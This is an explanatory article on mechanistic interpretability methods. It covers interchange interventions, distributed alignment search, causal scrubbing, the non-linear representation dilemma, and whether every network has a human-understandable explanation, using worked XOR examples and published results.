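The cases explanation scores 63% overall, but only 50%, which is chance, when the inputs differ. Including interventions that change nothing therefore inflates the IIA of an explanation with accurate outputs.

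"A and B differ" fails in only two interventions, both of which force h2 on and h1 off. In large networks, researchers cannot try every pair of inputs, so they estimate IIA from a random sample. Even in this small network, ten randomly chosen interventions would miss both failures about half the time. An algorithm with an IIA close to 100% may therefore still contain a definite error.

### Variables spread over several units

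An explanation can also fail because we looked for its variables in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with a network that computes "x1 and x2". Its hidden units are

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

and it outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

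The obvious algorithm stores x1 in one variable and x2 in another, then checks that both are on. Suppose we match these variables to h1 and h2, and copy h1 from the run on input 11 into the run on input 01. The algorithm now has both variables on and outputs 1. But h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, which sum to 1.54, so the network outputs 0.

The network stores both inputs, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate the axes back, one new coordinate equals x1 and the other equals x2. Copying the first coordinate from the run on input 11 into the run on input 01 puts the network in the same state it has on input 11, so it outputs 1. In these new coordinates, every interchange intervention agrees with the algorithm.

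Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such rotations automatically. DAS starts with a candidate algorithm and gradually adjusts the rotation to improve agreement under interchange interventions. They trained a network to judge whether the objects matched in both of two pairs or in neither. DAS found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that first checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the two results.

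They also used DAS on a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. It again found an IIA of 100%, this time for a variable that records whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they then found that the representation could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both identities also copies the relation between them, so the intervention works even though the network has not yet computed the relation. A perfect IIA can therefore show that the network has the information needed to determine a variable without showing that it has computed the variable.

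Rotation makes the search more flexible, which can reveal real structure. The next section covers maps with no restrictions.

### Causal abstraction

IIA is an approximate version of a stricter relation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules that determine each variable from others. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if it groups activations into variables and the following holds for every intervention i that has a translation:

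τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under τ(i)

Setting the input also counts as an intervention. Unlike IIA, this relation compares the values of all the algorithm's variables as well as the output, and it requires them to match in every case. "A and B differ" therefore does not satisfy it, despite an IIA of 94%.

Exact agreement is rare in trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. A researcher chooses which interventions to sample, how to measure the similarity of the two resulting states, and how to combine the measurements. IIA checks whether the outputs are equal and averages the results. Using the worst case instead of the average would give "A and B differ" the lowest possible score. As with the tests in the previous section, the result can depend on these choices.

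In an interchange analysis, researchers usually construct the map from activations to the algorithm's values by running the network and labelling the activations on each input with the algorithm's value on that input. This fails if two inputs produce the same activations but need different labels, as 01 and 10 do in the cases explanation. The map also covers only activations that some input produces. For example, the map for the XOR network has no label for h1 = 0.7, so the abstraction doesn't describe how the network would respond to that value.

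### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, start from what an explanation implies should make no difference. If a unit carries only the value of A, then we can replace its activation with one from any input that has the same A, and the network should work as before. If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, we can take its activation from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements at random and measures how much of the network's performance survives:

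Loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when outputs are paired with inputs at random. A score of 100% means the replacements did not increase the loss.

On input 01, the cases explanation has P = 0. If h1 carries only P, we should be able to give it the value it has on 00, 01 or 11 without changing the output. But h1 is 0 on input 00, and using that value wrongly turns the output off. If we replace both hidden units this way on every input, the network is right 61% of the time on average. Random pairing would be right 50% of the time, so the explanation recovers only 22% of the loss, counting each wrong output as a loss of 1.

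The gate explanation and "A and B differ" both recover 100%. In both, h1 carries A and h2 carries B, so they permit the same replacements. Causal scrubbing compares the network's scrubbed performance with its normal performance. It doesn't compare the network's output with the algorithm's final answer, so it misses an error that IIA detects.

Causal scrubbing also detects some errors that interchange interventions miss. Suppose an explanation places A at h1 and treats h2 as irrelevant, but still has the answer depend on whether both inputs are on. It passes all 16 interchange interventions at h1 because h2 keeps working normally. Causal scrubbing would replace h2 with random values, and the network would then be right only 69% of the time. Neither test is strictly stronger than the other, so an explanation that passes one should still be checked with the other.

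### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The interventions that expose "A and B differ" put the XOR network in a state that no input produces. Such states make interventions informative because they separate variables that normally vary together. But a network's response to an unusual state may not reflect how it works on real inputs. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for methods such as DAS.

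In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network that copies a number x from its input to its output. Its hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3, so x reaches the output through h3. They call h1 disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output, and h2 dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0.

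Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Copying h3 from the source changes the output to 5, as expected. We can also copy along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The source has a larger value than the base along that direction only because of h1. The intervention adds the difference equally to h1 and h2, which changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same result as copying h3, but it comes through a path that the network never uses.

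Makelov and colleagues test for this in real networks by removing the disconnected part of a direction and copying activations along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect a dormant path. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the same name task, copying activations between sentences in which the two names appear in opposite orders. They searched a block of units in layer 8 (counting from zero) and the residual stream, which is the running total that carries information between layers. Wang and colleagues had not found a significant role for that block.

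| What they copied | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole block slightly helped the model choose the right name, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of its preference for that name. Most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a true representation of the order of the names.

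They also show that copying along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the network's weights. This may explain why researchers can change a fact a model recalls by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, h3 has a disconnected part too, because raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues remove this part, which leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change.

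But that figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define copying for vectors of length one, and this vector is shorter, so it moves the activations only part of the way. If we rescale it to length one, the output becomes 5, which is the full effect. But the supposedly illusory direction also has its full effect when rescaled, because the output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer. The check can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the example doesn't support either side.

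Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden units would give the illusory direction the role of h3. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the block with the residual stream. Wu and colleagues argue more generally that the activations that real inputs produce usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so an accurate representation will often have a disconnected part. They see this as a fact about the geometry of networks and reject the word "illusion".

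They also object to the experiments. They interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and note that DAS has reached about 85% in other work. They add that a large reduction in logit difference may not change a model's answer. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50%, but the answer would be the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 50% reduction still matters, because several components often contribute to one signal, and three with this effect would change the answer.

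The two groups largely agree on the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. A researcher who required a high IIA would have rejected the doubtful direction in the block and kept the one in the residual stream. This is reassuring about DAS, but the evidence comes from only one task.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in a test of factual recall, where the directions they found changed the model's answers much more reliably. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may match only a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend fitting directions on many examples and testing them on new ones.

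Méloux and colleagues think that stating what an explanation is for resolves the dispute. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, a direction that reliably changes the output is useful, whichever path it activates. This resolves only part of the dispute, because Wu and colleagues also describe such directions as discoveries about the network's causal structure. To explain how the model processes real inputs, one has to show that the path is also active when nobody intervenes. For the direction in the eighth-layer block, the evidence suggests that the path is mostly inactive without intervention.

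## Why a perfect match can be empty

Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that gives the same answers as a network and is small enough to fit inside it matches the network perfectly under interchange interventions. All of these algorithms belong to the set of valid explanations V(M, T). So a valid explanation is guaranteed to exist but isn't unique, and we learn nothing about how the network works from an algorithm passing the test.

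### An empty match in the XOR network

In the cases explanation, P is "x1 without x2" and Q is "x2 without x1". No map can match this explanation to the original XOR network, because inputs 01 and 10 put the network's hidden units in the same state.

Two small changes to the network remove this obstacle. We replace each hidden unit's sharp threshold with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), where z is the unit's weighted sum minus its threshold. We also raise the weights on x2 from 1 to 1.1. The output still fires if h1 − h2 is at least 0.5 and is still correct on every input.

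| Input | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.998 | 0.018 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0 |

The four states now differ, so a lookup table can assign different values to each. Let the map turn each state into two new coordinates, u and v, which both equal 1 for input 00, 2 for 01, 3 for 10 and 4 for 11. We read P as 1 when u is 3, and Q as 1 when v is 2, which gives the right values on all four inputs.

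An interchange intervention copies u or v from one run into another and translates the result back into h1 and h2. If the inputs differ, this creates a combination that no input produces, such as u = 3 with v = 1. The map needs a hidden state for each of these combinations, and we can choose which one. When u = 3 and v = 1, P is 1 and the algorithm outputs 1, so we choose a state that makes the network's output fire, such as h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.1. When u = 1 and v = 4, the algorithm outputs 0, so we choose h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.1.

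These are the algorithm's answers for all 16 combinations:

| | Q from 00 | Q from 01 | Q from 10 | Q from 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P from 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P from 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P from 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P from 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal contains the four ordinary states, where the network is already right. Of the other 12 combinations, five need an output of 1 and seven need an output of 0. There are infinitely many hidden states on each side of the output's threshold, so we can give each combination its own hidden state on the correct side. The cases explanation then agrees with the network in all 32 interchange interventions, compared with 20 when we placed P at h1 and Q at h2.

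The network still doesn't compute "P or Q". We worked out "P or Q" for each combination ourselves and stored the answers in the map.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem extends this construction to networks with many layers. It allows a separate invertible map for each layer, and each variable of the algorithm gets its own coordinates. Interventions may only copy values that the network can produce on some input, possibly after an earlier intervention. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

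| Assumption | What it contributes to the proof |
|---|---|
| The set of inputs is countable, meaning that one could list them one by one | Inputs and interventions produce only countably many states, so the map always has unused states available |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | The activations determine the input, and therefore the value of every variable |
| At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer, without a tie | The map can always find a state that produces the answer it needs |
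| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, plus a spare unit in every layer | The spare coordinate carries information about the base input past an intervention |
| The network performs the task correctly, as the algorithm does | If nobody intervenes, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network's own answer is right |

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It first assigns a code to every list of activations that can occur, so that each coordinate of the code alone identifies the whole list. Such a code exists because there are only countably many lists but uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate then contains enough information to compute any variable.

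Interventions mix coordinates from different runs, which creates new combinations. The proof assigns each combination an unused list of activations that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for it. A network's output changes gradually with its activations, so if one list leads clearly to an answer, all sufficiently similar lists do too, and there is always an unused one. The last step pairs up the remaining lists so that the map is invertible everywhere.

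The XOR example didn't need a spare unit because "P or Q" depends only on the two variables we placed. An algorithm whose last step also used x1 would need one to preserve the base input's value of x1, which an intervention could otherwise erase.

Texts and digital images satisfy the first assumption. The second seems the most demanding, and the original XOR network violates it, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy it with probability one when their weights are random. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that distinct texts also lead to distinct final activations after training. Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The third assumption can fail if a language model has words it can never rank first, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is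 rare.

### What trained maps achieved

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and measured their IIA on new examples. They compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the units as they are, a linear map equivalent to a rotation, and a non-linear map made from a reversible neural network.

The first experiment used the earlier matching task with two pairs of objects and a network with three layers of 16 units, which was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results matched the network much less well in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex maps reached an IIA of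 over 80% even on a network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on all four model sizes while their weights were still random. After training, the scores were lower for the two smallest models.

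These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. A map can make up for a network that can't, because copying coordinates from a different sentence lets the map influence what later layers receive. The output is guaranteed to be the network's own answer only if the base and source are the same.

The search for a map sometimes failed. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starts. For one version, they found no good map even though it had learned the task. In the matching task, they also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and does everything else in the final step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm with over 99% accuracy, but it couldn't exceed 55% on 1.28 million. The map probably lacked the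 capacity for the complicated function that the proof describes.

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. The problem can't be dismissed as memorisation, because trained maps for random networks also worked on new sentences, although those sentences reused names from the training set. When the test sentences had entirely different names, no map worked for the random version of the largest model. For the trained version, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. This result comes from one model and one task, but it suggests that testing a map on new kinds of input is more informative than finding a high IIA on familiar ones.

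### Putnam's rock

Philosophers found a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object open to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a simple machine that moves between a finite number of states according to fixed rules.

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument with an automaton that alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in the seven minutes after noon s1 to s7. If we label s1, s3, s5 and s7 "A", and s2, s4 and s6 "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

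Chalmers replies that this only matches what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to move from A to B whenever it was in A, even if its surroundings had been different. It would also need the right transitions for any states it didn't happen to visit. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements an automaton's trace (the sequence of states on a particular run). Chalmers accepts that Putnam's labels capture a trace but denies that this is enough to implement the automaton.

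Requiring the right counterfactual behaviour rules out many rocks, but Chalmers shows that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose a device keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. We can label each possible record with the state an automaton would be in after those inputs, and use other dial positions for any states left over. The device then implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs, and matches all their counterfactual behaviour. For example, such a device that always outputs zero would implement a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero anyway.

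Chalmers's solution is to describe computations as interactions between several parts and require each part to occupy its own physical region. The labels must work for every combination of the parts' states. An ordinary record of inputs fails this test, but a system could still pass if each part stored a copy of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer within 100 steps, so no realistic system could do this. Chalmers thinks such a system still shouldn't count as an implementation and suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism, but leaves the details open.

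The theorem about networks uses nearly the same loophole. Each coordinate in the proof identifies the state of the whole layer, but a real number with unlimited precision can store that state without taking up more space. The alignment map also removes the requirement for separate regions, because each new coordinate may depend on every unit in the layer.

### Why counterfactual tests don't settle it

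Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, since they show what a network would output if a variable had a different value. But the map determines which change to the activations counts as giving the variable that value. In the XOR example, the network would output 1 if h1 were 0.9 and h2 were 0.1, but we called these activations "P = 1 and Q = 0" only because they gave the output we wanted.

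When they introduced distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues noted that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build this into their definition of implementation, which is relative to a permitted class of maps.

They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit for the matching task. The circuit computes D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and D2, which is the final answer. The second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so an invertible map translates this circuit into one that checks each pair separately. But to make the translated circuit treat the first pair as matching, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it depends only on the second pair. It isn't obvious that a circuit that needs this rewriting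 was checking the pairs separately.

Researchers often want to know where in the network each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement doesn't determine this.

### Allowing only linear maps

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. This works in the modified XOR network, where the best rotation gives the cases explanation 22 agreements out of 32. The states for inputs 01 and 10 are almost identical, and a rotation keeps them almost identical, whereas the lookup table gave them unrelated codes.

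Sutter and colleagues tested this remedy on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether "X and Y, or Y and Z" is true, where X, Y and Z each say that a pair of objects matches. One algorithm computes "X and Y" and "Y and Z" separately, then combines them with "or". Another computes "X or Z", then checks that Y is also true. They trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others the second. At the layer where they had trained the variables to appear, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect IIA and the wrong one about 75% or 65%, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

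This is good evidence that non-linear maps can hide a real difference. It is weaker evidence for linear maps in general, because training placed each variable in its own set of units, where a linear map was bound to recover it.

Linear maps may also miss variables that a network represents non-linearly. Restricting the map therefore risks missing real structure, but without the restriction everything matches. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

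The evidence on whether networks represent variables linearly is mixed. Geiger and colleagues list linear methods that have worked for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, but these studies assumed linearity, so they don't show how often it fails. Linearity does fail in some small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a vector stored the symbol and its size stored the symbol's position.

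In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. However, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a non-linear representation. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Geiger and colleagues count such features as linear but multi-dimensional. A linear map that is allowed two coordinates can find the plane containing the circle.

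Researchers were still working on both linear and non-linear approaches in 2026. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search as a search over linear subspaces. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains an invertible non-linear map by copying values between inputs that have a feature and inputs that lack it. Sutter and colleagues trained maps in a similar way and got perfect scores on random networks, so a successful intervention of this sort is not enough evidence that the model itself uses the variable.

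### Penalising complicated maps

A less strict remedy is to allow non-linear maps but penalise complex ones. In the XOR example, any sensible penalty would favour the gate explanation, because the cases explanation needs a table with 12 specially chosen states and the gate explanation does not.

The language-model experiments offer some support for this approach, since simpler maps were enough once the model had learned more of the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, but maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

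Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have supplied part of the solution.

Researchers also have no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. They had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of its description, but never settled on one method. Any penalty on complexity assumes that networks store variables in a form that is simple by the researcher's chosen measure. The trend during training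 supports this assumption for one variable in one family of models.

### Comparing with random networks

Researchers can also run the same method on a network with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the score isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

This kind of check predates the dilemma. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 test of image heat maps by Adebayo and colleagues. They randomised a network's weights, or trained it on random labels, and many methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit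 alternatives and reporting how uncertain the result is.

The comparison assumes that a random network doesn't already carry out the algorithm. This is reasonable for the names task, since the random models couldn't do the task. But a random network still preserves information about its input, which is enough to construct a map under the theorem. A high score on a random network therefore shows that the maps are too flexible, not that the explanation of the trained network is false.

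An explanation that scores higher on a trained network than on a random one may still be false. Training can make information easier for a map to use, which may raise the scores of wrong algorithms as well as right ones. In the networks with a known algorithm, the wrong algorithm still reached 65% or 75% with linear maps. Researchers could reject it only by comparing it with the right algorithm on the same trained network.

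## Must there be an explanation that people can understand?

If researchers allow any invertible map, a valid explanation of a network always exists, but the map may be a vast lookup table that nobody can learn anything from. People who ask whether every network has an explanation usually want one that they could understand. The claim that every network has such an explanation is much stronger, and nobody has proved it.

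### Four existence claims

Whether an explanation must exist depends on what we demand of it.

| Claim: every network has an explanation that... | Status |
|---|---|
| is accurate | True, because the full record of the calculation is accurate |
| is accurate and much shorter than that record | False for some networks, such as those that store random data |
| consists of parts that a person can understand | Unknown for large models, though recent evidence is encouraging |
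| a person can grasp as a whole, to a stated precision | Depends on the precision, and unknown even for some very small networks |

The zip file was short but unintelligible. An encyclopaedia is the opposite, very long but with readable entries.

An explanation can even be longer than the complete rules of the system it explains. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining why some pattern keeps appearing might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells. ARC expects it to be significantly harder to find an explanation that people can understand than to find any explanation at all.

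### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns intelligences that contain implicit explanations of the world and belong to some "explanatory complexity class". The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak version is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures and do not argue for either.

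They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Similarly, people might be able to understand any mind in a comparable class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe what would make the principle false. People can learn some of the concepts that a model uses and they don't yet understand. The rest are what they call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. The principle holds only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant to the model's behaviour.

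The strong version is hard to assess because nobody has defined an explanatory complexity class. If we defined it as the class of minds that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. The allowance of "enough time" also needs a limit. Given unlimited time, a person could check every multiplication in a language model by hand, so the principle is only interesting if understanding requires more than following each step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask other researchers to make the conjecture precise and then try to prove or refute it.

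They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, needs at least the weak version to be true. This seems right if the aim is for people to understand how whole models work. Someone who only wants to know why a model makes one kind of mistake needs much less, and explanations that only machines can read would not depend on the weak version.

### From generalising to understanding

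Although they don't argue for the principle, their account of what networks learn suggests an argument with four steps:

1. The network generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it never saw in training.
2. It can do this only because it has picked up regularities in the training data, so it contains structure.
3. Structure is compressibility. A process has structure if we can describe it in fewer bits than a list of everything it produces.
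4. People can learn the concepts in the compressed description.

The model case is a pendulum. We could list its position at every moment, but an equation and a starting position contain the same information and also explain why the pendulum is where it is.

The argument covers only what a network does by generalising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks trained on randomised data may memorise answers without generalising, and that others may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Large language models probably generalise, memorise and use such heuristics, because they have to recall birthdays as well as follow grammar.

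### Why memorised answers have no short explanation

A counting argument limits how far anyone can compress what a network has memorised. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than n − k bits, and in any fixed language each of these shorter strings can describe only one string. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the n-bit strings can be shortened by more than k bits.

Suppose we toss a coin for each of 1,000 names and train a network to answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The answers form a string of 1,000 random bits. If an explanation lets a reader who knows the names predict every answer, it must contain this string in some form. The chance that the string can be shortened by more than 20 bits is less than one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A much shorter explanation therefore almost certainly doesn't exist, so better research methods would not help us find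 one.

We could still give a short account of how the network stores the answers and looks them up. It would explain that the network outputs "yes" for a particular name because it memorised that answer. But nobody could use this account to predict the answer for another name without looking at the weights. Many of the facts in a language model are similar. For example, no rule leads from a person's name to their birthday.

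This is a problem for the strong version of Explanatory Optimism only if understanding requires a short description of the content. A person who can look up any entry in a long, readable list arguably understands the content well enough.

### Rules of thumb, short programs and unfamiliar concepts

A network that generalises may still be hard to understand. Imagine one that takes 30 inputs, each on or off, and answers yes or no. A full table of its answers has about a billion entries. Suppose the network follows rules and exceptions that take 10 million bits to write down. These are a hundred times shorter than the table, so the network clearly has structure. But they would fill a couple of long novels, and there may be no general principle behind them.

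Even a very short description of a network may not help people understand it. The specification of SHA-256, a standard method of scrambling data, fits on a few pages and anyone can follow it step by step, but its designers intended that nobody could predict the result without carrying out all the steps. Networks trained on natural data are unlikely to be this hard to understand, because they learn regularities that people also notice, such as grammar and the shapes of objects. That expectation rests on the data and doesn't follow from the network having a short description.

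The remaining doubt is whether people could understand an explanation that uses concepts they lack. Dario Amodei (2025), who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often find the patterns hard to understand and gain no biological insight from them. He adds that recent research shows interpretability can help, which suggests that people can learn some of these concepts. It would be much harder to show that people cannot understand a concept, because researchers who fail to explain it may not have found the right explanation yet.

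### How much precision?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's "koan" that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Both choices can determine whether an explanation exists.

The network that memorised 1,000 coin tosses shows why the scale matters. If an explanation may get a fraction e of the answers wrong, the shortest one needs about

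1,000 × (1 − H(e)) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Errors allowed | Shortest explanation |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000 bits |
| 1% | 919 bits |
| 10% | 531 bits |
| 25% | 189 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

This network has an explanation of under 200 bits if we accept errors on a quarter of the names, but not if we accept errors on only a tenth. If we accept errors on half, a reader could guess without any explanation.

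Explanations of real networks involve a similar trade-off, but because these networks have structure, a small loss of precision may make their explanations much shorter. The errors could be concentrated in unusual inputs, though, so an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time may be wrong about every input of the one kind that matters.

### Small networks that people have tried to explain fully

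The best evidence about complete explanations comes from networks small enough for people to study every weight. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at ARC on networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The most thoroughly studied ones take a list of random numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, a and b. Hilton gives a hand-written version that is easy to follow, with two hidden units that can't go below zero. After the network reads a, the first unit holds a if a is positive, and the second holds −a if a is negative. When it reads b, it combines these values with b so that the first unit becomes b − a if b is larger, and the second becomes a − b if a is larger. The other unit is zero in each case, so which unit is active determines the output.

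The trained version works nearly the same way, but compares slightly different multiples of a and b. The researchers calculated from its weights that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.

Hilton thinks the team "more-or-less" fully understands a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. They have not managed to fully explain the next one they studied closely, which has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

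They did find some structure in it. Several units approximately track the largest number so far, or the largest number when one position is left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But their network has 22 hidden units and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network presumably uses a less tidy method.

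By Hilton's demanding standard, an explanation should let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. The partial account of the 432-parameter network might pass a looser standard. The team's failure shows that a network can be hard to explain even when it is tiny, its task is simple and the researchers know exactly what the task is, though it doesn't prove that no full explanation exists. Hilton points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in the collection, so anyone who hopes to understand those models fully will probably need to understand networks like these first.

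### What feature dictionaries leave out

For large models, researchers usually ask how much of the behaviour an explanation captures. One popular method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions in a layer's activations. We can think of the list as a dictionary of features. The method rewrites each set of activations h as a sum of a few entries:

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

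Here each d is a direction from the dictionary, each a is its strength on this input, nearly all the strengths are zero, and b is a constant. Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept. (A later section discusses whether two training runs produce the same dictionary.)

To measure what the dictionary misses, researchers replace h with ĥ inside the model and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next word. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the increase in loss for nine language models. The last column of the table converts this increase into the typical drop in p.

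| Model | Loss before | Added loss | Added loss as a share of the original | Drop in the probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 2.0% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 2.8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.73 | 0.089 | 3.3% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 4.6% | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 21% |

Handling the main direction of variation separately from the dictionary reduced the added loss in all nine models. It fell by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 11% for each of the others.

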